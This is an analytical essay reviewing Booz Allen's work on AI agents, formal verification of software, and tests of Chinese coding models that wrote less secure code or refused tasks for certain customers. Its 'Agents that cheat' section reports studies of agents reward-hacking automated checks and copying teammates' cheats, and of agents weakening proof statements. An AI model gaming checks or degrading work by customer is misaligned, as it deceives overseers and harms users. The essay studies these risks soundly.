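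Two other parts of the comparison are even weaker. Predictable responses helped make the aircraft safe, but the authors call the reasoning of language models "non-deterministic and often unpredictable". Parallel flight computers protect passengers because engineers design them not to fail in the same way at the same time. The proposed audit agents follow this idea and would ideally run on different models, but Booz Allen's 2024 paper points out that an attack on one model often works on similar ones, and describes an attack that worked on models from several developers. Audit agents are likely to be most useful where there is one right answer, such as an account balance, since two good summaries of the same intelligence would differ anyway.

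### How a proof works

If engineers can state a limit exactly, they may be able to prove that a program stays within it. An article in V5 covers formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a program has a stated property for all inputs, including untested ones. Wyatt Chaffee, a director of technology innovation at Booz Allen, wrote the article, which includes Vass's interview with Byron Cook. Cook leads automated reasoning, the use of software to find such proofs, at Amazon Web Services, where Vass used to work.

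The method has four steps:

1. **Specification:** engineers state in precise logic what the program must always or never do.
2. **Model:** they translate the program into logical formulas, usually with software.
3. **Solver:** a program searches for any input that would violate the specification.
4. **Result:** the solver either shows that no such input exists, which is a proof, or produces one, which is a counterexample. After a counterexample, engineers fix the program or the specification and run the solver again.

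Suppose a program finds the midpoint of two whole numbers by adding them and halving the sum. Each number takes up 32 bits, so it has about 4.3 billion possible values. At a million tests a second, testing every pair would take about 585,000 years. A program with only one such input would take about 72 minutes, so Chaffee's own illustration, a function on 32-bit numbers, would be practical to test completely if it had a single input.

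The specification requires the result to lie between the two numbers. A solver treats both numbers as unknowns and searches for a pair that breaks this rule. It finds that the rule fails when both numbers are 2,147,483,648. Their sum is one more than the largest number that 32 bits can hold, so it wraps around to zero, and the program gives a midpoint of zero.

The engineers then change the program so that it halves the difference between the numbers and adds the result to the smaller one. Half the difference can't be negative or larger than the whole difference, so the answer always lies between the two numbers. This holds for every pair, and the solver can reach the same conclusion without trying them all. When a line of search ends in a contradiction, a modern solver identifies the cause and rules out all other combinations that share it.

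Engineers already use these methods where errors have serious consequences. A division error in Intel's Pentium processor cost the company about $475 million after 1994 and helped bring formal methods into chip design. Amazon uses a solver to check who can access what in its cloud, and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has put verified software on a helicopter. Chaffee suggests a similar layer for AI that would check a model's output against formal rules before a user saw it. It could, for example, block a drug dose above a set limit, but that would not establish that the patient needed the drug.

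Chaffee says that automated reasoning can ensure that a system keeps its critical properties "no matter the input, environment, or adversary". Cook is more careful, saying that a proof about a program assumes that the compiler, processor and network work correctly, although engineers can test those assumptions too. He also says that the tools sometimes fail to return an answer, because no method can answer every question about every program.

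### What a proof can miss

A more common problem is that the specification leaves something out. Suppose an agency writes a rule that no account without a secret clearance may open a secret file, and a solver proves that the access software always follows it. The agency then gives an AI agent a cleared account. An employee with no clearance asks the agent for a summary of a secret file, and the agent opens the file and sends one. The proof still holds because no uncleared account opened the file, but the employee now has secret information because the rule didn't restrict who could receive a file's contents. The combined identities that Lebert and colleagues recommend would close this gap, but only if someone thought to include them in the specification.

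Chaffee warns that engineers may prove "the wrong thing" if the specification doesn't match the code. He and Cook both expect language models to make specifications easier to write. Models may help, but they also make mistakes that are hard to spot. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe a test in which a model had to translate a deliberately false statement into formal logic: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x + 2) = 51. The correct answer is 45. The model specified that x was a natural number, which made the false statement provable because no natural number satisfies the first condition.

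Tolmach and Klaus write for Runtime Verification, which sells verification services, so they have a reason to stress the need for experts. But they also cite benchmark results showing that when leading models wrote specifications of real systems, the syntax was nearly always right, but agreement with the code was only about 46%.

The same limit applies to zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that V5 also covers. An intelligence agency might want to know that a partner's classified AI model ran correctly and under agreed rules, but the partner can't show it the model. The partner would first commit to the model cryptographically, so that it couldn't swap in another one later, and then generate a proof for the agency to check. The agency would learn only that the partner followed the rules, and the model's answer could still be wrong. In their article for Booz Allen, Dworaczyk, Hauser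 and Hanson expect the technique to reach commercial maturity outside the blockchain industry in two to five years. They list serious obstacles, including the computing power needed to generate proofs, delays and a lack of standards.

### The falling cost of proof

Chaffee advises agencies to verify only their most critical code, such as the part that authorizes users or updates a ledger, and to test the rest. He says verification takes time, money, energy and skills that are in short supply. Cook says that the computing is fairly cheap but the expertise is rare. Amazon has about 350 people with PhDs working on automated reasoning, which few agencies could match.

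The cost argument became much weaker within months of V5's publication. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries in a project with the verification company Theorem. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). Anthropic said such work no longer needs years of expert effort.

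Other projects support the same argument. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how researchers used AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating system kernel with 6,657 lines of code. The project took 102 days and uncovered 11 bugs. Experts spent years verifying seL4, an earlier kernel of about 8,700 lines. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) had expected AI to make verification much cheaper, partly because a small checking program rejects any invalid proof and the model tries again, so its mistakes do little harm.

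But these proofs cover narrow properties. Anthropic's apply to 239 test entry points, to inputs under 64 megabytes and to a model of one kind of computer, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Within those limits, the programs will not crash, misuse memory or fail their built-in checks. An image library could meet that standard and still return the wrong picture. *SafeJIT* (2026) describes a program that runs JavaScript code, for which AI agents wrote both the code and the proofs. It likewise reports a proof that the program is safe, but not that it computes the right results.

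People still have to decide what to prove. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote proofs for parts of a data-compression library, but humans kept control over the models and specifications.

An agency could therefore reasonably ask for proofs against crashes and memory errors in much more of its software than Chaffee suggests. His advice still makes sense for more complicated properties, mainly because knowledgeable people have to say what the software should do and check that the specification matches.

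### Agents that cheat

An agent that worked around all of these safeguards without an attacker's help would test them harder. Lebert and colleagues discuss agents that make mistakes and attackers who manipulate agents, but not models that cheat or deceive of their own accord. They come closest when they advise monitoring agents "as potential insider threats". Cook gives a better reason for concern in his interview, where he says that agents are not afraid of losing their jobs or going to jail, so the controls that work on employees no longer hold.

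*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, using six leading models and about 20,000 agents, on agents that cheat on a task to pass an automated check. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. Agents also went on to cheat on new problems.

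These results raise problems for several of the article's recommendations. Defining good performance in measurable terms is sensible, but an agent can meet the measure without doing the work. A reviewer can reject a cheat but leave it in a shared record, where other agents may copy it. An audit agent could learn the same cheat if it reads the first agent's work before repeating the task. Formal proof is also vulnerable. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an agent rewarded for completing a proof has an incentive to weaken the statement it is proving.

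Narrow permissions and the ability to shut an agent down would still limit the damage from misconduct, whatever its cause. They would do less to stop an agency from accepting work that only looked finished. To prevent that, the agency would also need checks that the agents can't see and a way to keep rejected work out of the agents' shared records, and the article recommends neither.

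## The case against Chinese AI models and the firm's advice to Congress

In its advice on AI agents, Booz Allen recommends limiting what any model can reach, watching it and never trusting it. But it wants the government to keep Chinese models out of federal software and critical infrastructure altogether.

Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) describes the May 2026 tests that the firm uses as evidence. In a later Booz Allen webinar, *There are major risks with allowing Chinese LLMs to code*, Justin Page of the security research team said the work began with a large commercial customer that wanted to use Chinese models for coding. His team noticed odd behavior in one model and designed an experiment to see whether others shared it.

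### How the test worked

Booz Allen compared four Chinese models with one American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, on eight coding tasks listed in its *What's in America's Code? (Technical Appendix)*. The models had to write a new program, such as a login system, in four tasks and change an existing one in three. In the last task, they had to find ten security flaws that the testers had planted in about 700 lines of code.

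The testers kept each task the same and changed the instruction that came before it. The basic instruction described the model as a helpful assistant that generates code. For the main comparison, they added "for a United States federal agency". Other versions named an American bank, a Chinese government agency, a Uyghur human rights group or a local restaurant.

They also wrote five longer persona prompts, which describe the user, but these are harder to compare fairly. The neutral persona is simply a senior software engineer. The American one works for a defense contractor, must meet strict security standards and takes pride in "hardened, production-grade code". A model might write safer code for the American persona only because of these hints about security. The published comparison avoids this problem by using the short instruction.

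Page said the team scored the code with automated analysis, review by a language model and a search for known patterns of bad code. The company gives no formula for combining these checks into a single score. A company source told Fox News that the flaws included passwords written into the code, outdated encryption and openings for SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into an input. These are familiar mistakes, and the team found them partly with ordinary tools, so the report's description of them as "highly obfuscated" is odd.

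The report also doesn't give the number of runs for each condition. It cites more than 2,800 trials and its appendix 3,389, of which the team scored only 1,016 for vulnerabilities. The company attributes the difference to refusals, but the five models on average refused only about 35% of even the politically sensitive tasks. The team repeated "key tests" up to 15 times. Five models, eight tasks, 27 versions of the short instruction and two languages make 2,160 possible combinations, with an average of less than half a scored run for each. The team presumably concentrated its runs on the comparisons it published, but without the counts, outsiders can't tell whether a small change is more than chance.

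Page said the testing software adds runs when it detects a possible effect, to make sure the effect is statistically significant. This is reasonable if the team then checks the effect on fresh runs, but adding runs until a result passes the threshold produces too many false positives. The company has not published margins of error or significance tests.

### What the models did

| Model | Developer | Change in vulnerability score for a US agency | Refusal rate on sensitive US government tasks |
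|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | Alibaba | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | MiniMax | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | −18% | 2% |

A higher score means less secure code. The refusal rates also appear in Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*.

The firm's argument about code depends mostly on the results for Qwen. Booz Allen (2026) said in its press release that three of the four Chinese models produced "significantly more vulnerable code" for the US government, but the increase for DeepSeek, one of the three, was 5%.

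The evidence on refusals is stronger. For most of the sensitive tasks, the team wrote a matching version about Russia. A model that helps the US Navy track Russian ships but won't help it track Chinese ones is treating China differently, not just avoiding military work. Kimi repeatedly cited Chinese law when it refused requests about Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. MiniMax refused to check the code of a US weapons system for security flaws. An agency that works on Taiwan would have good reason to avoid such models, even if they write good code.

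The company still overstates this result. The appendix says every Chinese model refused the China version "in all cases", which is impossible if DeepSeek refused only 8% of the time. Of the 20 prompts, eleven are about China and nine about Russia, and the apps for Chinese whistleblowers and for Uyghurs abroad have no Russian counterparts. A refusal is also a different kind of problem from a hidden flaw, because the user can see it and switch to another model.

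### The missing baselines

The company shows each model's baseline score, for code with no named customer, on a bar chart with a scale up to 3.5, but does not print the values. Help Net Security reports that Kimi had the lowest score, below Claude. This counts against the report's general claim that Chinese models write less secure code.

Without the baselines, the percentages do not show which model wrote the safest code for a US agency. Qwen's score was multiplied by 2.3 and MiniMax's by 1.2, so Qwen would still have written safer code than MiniMax if its starting score was less than about 52% of MiniMax's. Kimi's score stayed level while Claude's improved by 18%, so Kimi would still have written safer code if its baseline was more than 18% below Claude's.

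Claude's improvement may also be partly due to how Booz Allen counts flaws. In the webinar, the firm's speakers said Claude wrote much more code when the customer was a federal agency. The appendix calls Kimi's result "vulnerability density". If the score measures flaws per line, a longer program can score better without having fewer flaws.

### Chinese origin or something else

The report measured Qwen's rise by comparing the model with itself, so the choice of American model does not affect that result. But the report also says that country of origin affects code quality, and one American model is not enough to show that. Claude is closed and expensive, while the four Chinese models are cheaper and have open weights, which anyone can download and run. Price, openness or capability could explain the difference just as well as nationality. Including one of NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron models,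 which the webinar's speakers praised, would have helped.

Capability might also explain Qwen's rise, because irrelevant words in a prompt may distract a weaker model more easily. The report does not test this.

Kimi, a Chinese model, is the clearest exception. It refused about a third of the sensitive tasks, citing Chinese law, but its code was no worse when written for a US agency. Political training alone therefore doesn't seem enough to cause the effect.

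Page said that some models, on learning that the customer was a US agency, spent up to 150 lines of reasoning on what Chinese policy allowed, and he suggested that this made their code worse. This is plausible, but the team could read the full reasoning of only three models, DeepSeek, Kimi and MiniMax. The explanation is therefore hardest to check for Qwen, which showed by far the largest effect.

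The team also ran conditions in which the customer was a Chinese government agency or a local restaurant, but the company has not published vulnerability scores for either. Those scores could have settled part of the question. If Qwen wrote equally bad code for the Chinese agency, the trigger would be government customers in general rather than Americans. If the code was just as bad for the restaurant, almost any extra phrase in the prompt might be the cause.

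Scores can vary considerably between personas even without a political cause. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) covers 16,117 pieces of code from GPT-OSS-120B, an American open-weight model. A security scanner flagged 48 issues in code written for the neutral user and between 34 and 71 for users of different demographic groups, with no systematic pattern. The study did not test government customers, but its results are a reason to give little weight to changes of 5% or 20% from a smaller experiment.

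Booz Allen reports that it found no backdoors and has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws deliberately. Lennart Heim, an AI researcher formerly at RAND, told Fox News that the study seemed credible but that deliberate sabotage with these triggers was "pretty implausible". He thought the flaws were more likely a side effect of political training, and expected the difference in security to be fairly small in practice.

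### Two other studies

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), a larger study, had already found something similar in an older model, DeepSeek-R1. The security company gave the model 50 coding tasks, each with 121 combinations of customer and place, and ran each prompt five times, for 30,250 responses. A language model judged the code, and a person checked its judgment on 85 samples and found it was right about vulnerable code 91% of the time.

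CrowdStrike found that 19% of the DeepSeek model's code was vulnerable when prompts contained no trigger words. This rose to 27.2%, an increase of about 43%, when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. That seems to be the largest effect among the 121 combinations, so luck may have exaggerated it. But the code was also significantly less secure when prompts mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong. CrowdStrike thought DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code. It suggested that political training may have taught the model negative associations with these groups, which then affected unrelated work.

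CrowdStrike's study makes it more plausible that politics can affect the code a model writes, though it is much weaker evidence that American customers get worse code. Its prompts included customers "based in the USA", but the effects it highlighted all involved subjects that are sensitive inside China.

*Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026), published by SecurityWeek in October, reported a closer test. The study is *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026), from Hirundo, a company that promotes a way to remove unwanted behavior from trained models. Hirundo ran a compact version of Qwen3-Coder on its own machines and had it build the same web service for different customers. Hirundo then attacked each working program with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public benchmark. This measure is better than a vulnerability score because it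 counts only flaws that an attacker could use.

Hirundo collected 190 programs for a US defense contractor and 190 for a Chinese one. The American contractor's programs were 19% more likely to be hackable. *中国AlibabaのAI「Qwen3-Coder」、米防衛企業向けと指定すると生成アプリの70％でサイバー攻撃が成立* (三村, 2026), a Japanese news article, reports the underlying rates as 70% and 59%. The gap of 11 percentage points has a margin of error of about ten points, so the effect is probably real but could be very small.

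This supports the direction of Booz Allen's finding for Qwen but doesn't confirm its size. Booz Allen compared a US agency with an unnamed customer, while Hirundo's 19% compares American and Chinese contractors. The measures also differ. If 59% of programs are already hackable, that share can rise by at most about 70%, so a 130% increase is impossible. Another of Luria's comparisons is closer to Booz Allen's. When the prompt also asked for secure code, the US contractor's programs were 27% more likely to be hackable than a neutral customer's, but that result is based on only 70 programs per prompt.

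In the two studies, DeepSeek-R1 had the larger percentage rise, 43% against Qwen's 19%, but it ended with 27.2% of its code vulnerable, while Qwen ended with 70% of its programs hackable. Without the baselines, the percentage rises are misleading about how much bad code each test produced. The tasks were different, so these figures do not rank the models.

### What the company asks for

The report makes requests of four groups:

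- **Congress and the administration** should block Chinese and other untrusted models by default in government and critical infrastructure, including from the software supply chain.
- **Infrastructure operators and government contractors** should find such models in their systems and development tools and replace them.
- **Other companies** should keep untrusted foreign models away from sensitive coding unless they test them independently, control them by contract and monitor them continuously.
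- **American AI developers** should offer cheaper models that can compete with Chinese ones.

The Pentagon and some other agencies already ban Chinese models on their own systems. The main change would be to extend the ban to the companies that write software for the government. Booz Allen says it uses only American models, so it would have little to change, while a competitor that relies on cheaper Chinese models could face high costs.

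The report uses two standards for deciding what to ban. In some places it recommends excluding models that nobody can prove trustworthy, and in others it recommends restricting models by country of origin. A behavioral test might clear Kimi for writing a payroll program but reject it for work on Taiwan, while a rule based on origin would exclude it from both without testing. The government also doesn't always treat American AI companies as trusted. The Pentagon still listed Anthropic, maker of the one American model tested, as a supply chain risk in September, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026).

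Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in a standard based on testing. Help Net Security points out that the company sells AI evaluation services. In the report, Booz Allen writes that America needs advanced ways to evaluate foreign models and, in the same paragraph, that it has invested in the "expertise, tools, and tradecraft" to do so. This interest does not make the results wrong, but it is a good reason for the company to publish its scores, run counts and code so that others can check them.

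Booz Allen ends by comparing the spread of Chinese AI models to that of telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. The two companies sold cheap equipment to American carriers for years before Washington acted, and the country is still paying billions of dollars to remove it. Booz Allen argues that Chinese models are spreading faster and that removing them now would be "orders of magnitude cheaper" than doing it later, but it gives no calculation.

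The comparison is partly right. Companies build products on cheap models and then find them hard to replace, and code stays in use long after the model that wrote it is gone. But a downloaded model can run without a connection to its developer, and a company can often switch models without changing hardware. Programmers can also inspect and repair the code. The report calls such code "untraceable and unmitigable", but Medairy said in the webinar that agencies could reduce the risk with more scanning and repair.

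Medairy worried more about a Chinese model making decisions inside a finished system, perhaps in an agent supplied by a subcontractor several tiers down. He recommended detailed lists of what is in the software that agencies buy. This risk seems a better argument for restrictions than the one about code, because ordinary code review will not show how such a model will behave. But the argument depends mainly on the refusals and political bias, and only a little on the 130% figure for Qwen.

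### The case against a ban

Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and research fellow at King's College London, told Fox News that the report's stronger claims were "not fully supported as presented". He objected to drawing conclusions about Chinese models as a class, and he thought the prompts were unnatural because a real official would be unlikely to tell a coding model about working for the FBI. The company replied in its webinar that ordinary developers, especially at startups, often mention their customer. Heim added that AI agents may pick up the same information from a license notice in existing code. On this point, the company's argument seems stronger.

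Olejnik also objects to a ban for reasons unrelated to the prompts. He uses American and Chinese open models every day and finds the Chinese ones useful because they perform well and are free to download. He argued that prohibiting them would hurt innovation and national security, and that American and European companies should instead release strong open-weight models of their own. Booz Allen also wants cheaper American models, so the disagreement is mainly over whether to remove the Chinese ones before good replacements exist.

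Banning Chinese models in the meantime could remove a useful defensive tool for organizations that cannot send their code to a cloud provider. The security company SRLabs ran a newer Qwen model on a laptop to look for flaws in two applications, without sending any source code to an outside service. The model produced about as many findings as leading cloud models, some of them new, though SRLabs warned that this did not make it equally capable.

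Open weights also let users change a model. Hirundo says that after it removed Qwen's political training, the gaps between customers disappeared and the model wrote working programs as often as before on ten other tasks. Hirundo is promoting this method, so others should repeat the test. If the result holds, a rule based only on origin would exclude a model even after someone had fixed the problem.

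A ban would not make federal code secure, either. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a test of four recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 200 tasks. Only 24% to 36% of their answers both worked and avoided the flaw the task was designed to expose. The security company Checkmarx paid for the study and benefits from such findings. Still, the results suggest that agencies need to check code from American models as carefully as code from Chinese ones.

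### The company and Congress

Booz Allen was already advising lawmakers on AI in December 2023, when Rozanski gave a statement to the Senate's AI forum. None of the four Chinese models in the test existed then. In the later report, the firm gives more specific advice, asking Congress to exclude particular products from a market in which Booz Allen is a leading seller. Medairy has also written a separate position paper proposing four changes to US cyber policy so that the government can respond faster to AI-driven attacks, according to ExecutiveBiz.

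Some lawmakers agree with the company. Senator Tom Cotton said, after Fox News showed him the report, that the government should not buy software from companies that use Chinese coding tools. On November 20, two House committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, released a joint investigation. Moolenaar's committee announced it in *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026). Like Booz Allen, the chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE and want a competitive American alternative. They warn that removing the models later would take years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

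In their foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, the chairmen say their evidence includes documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, classified briefings, and a September advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI. The foreword does not mention Booz Allen. The chairmen also consulted cybersecurity executives and industry representatives whom they do not name, so the company may have taken part. But the similarity between the company's arguments and theirs does not prove that it influenced them, and the committees opened their investigation in April, a month before Booz Allen ran its tests.
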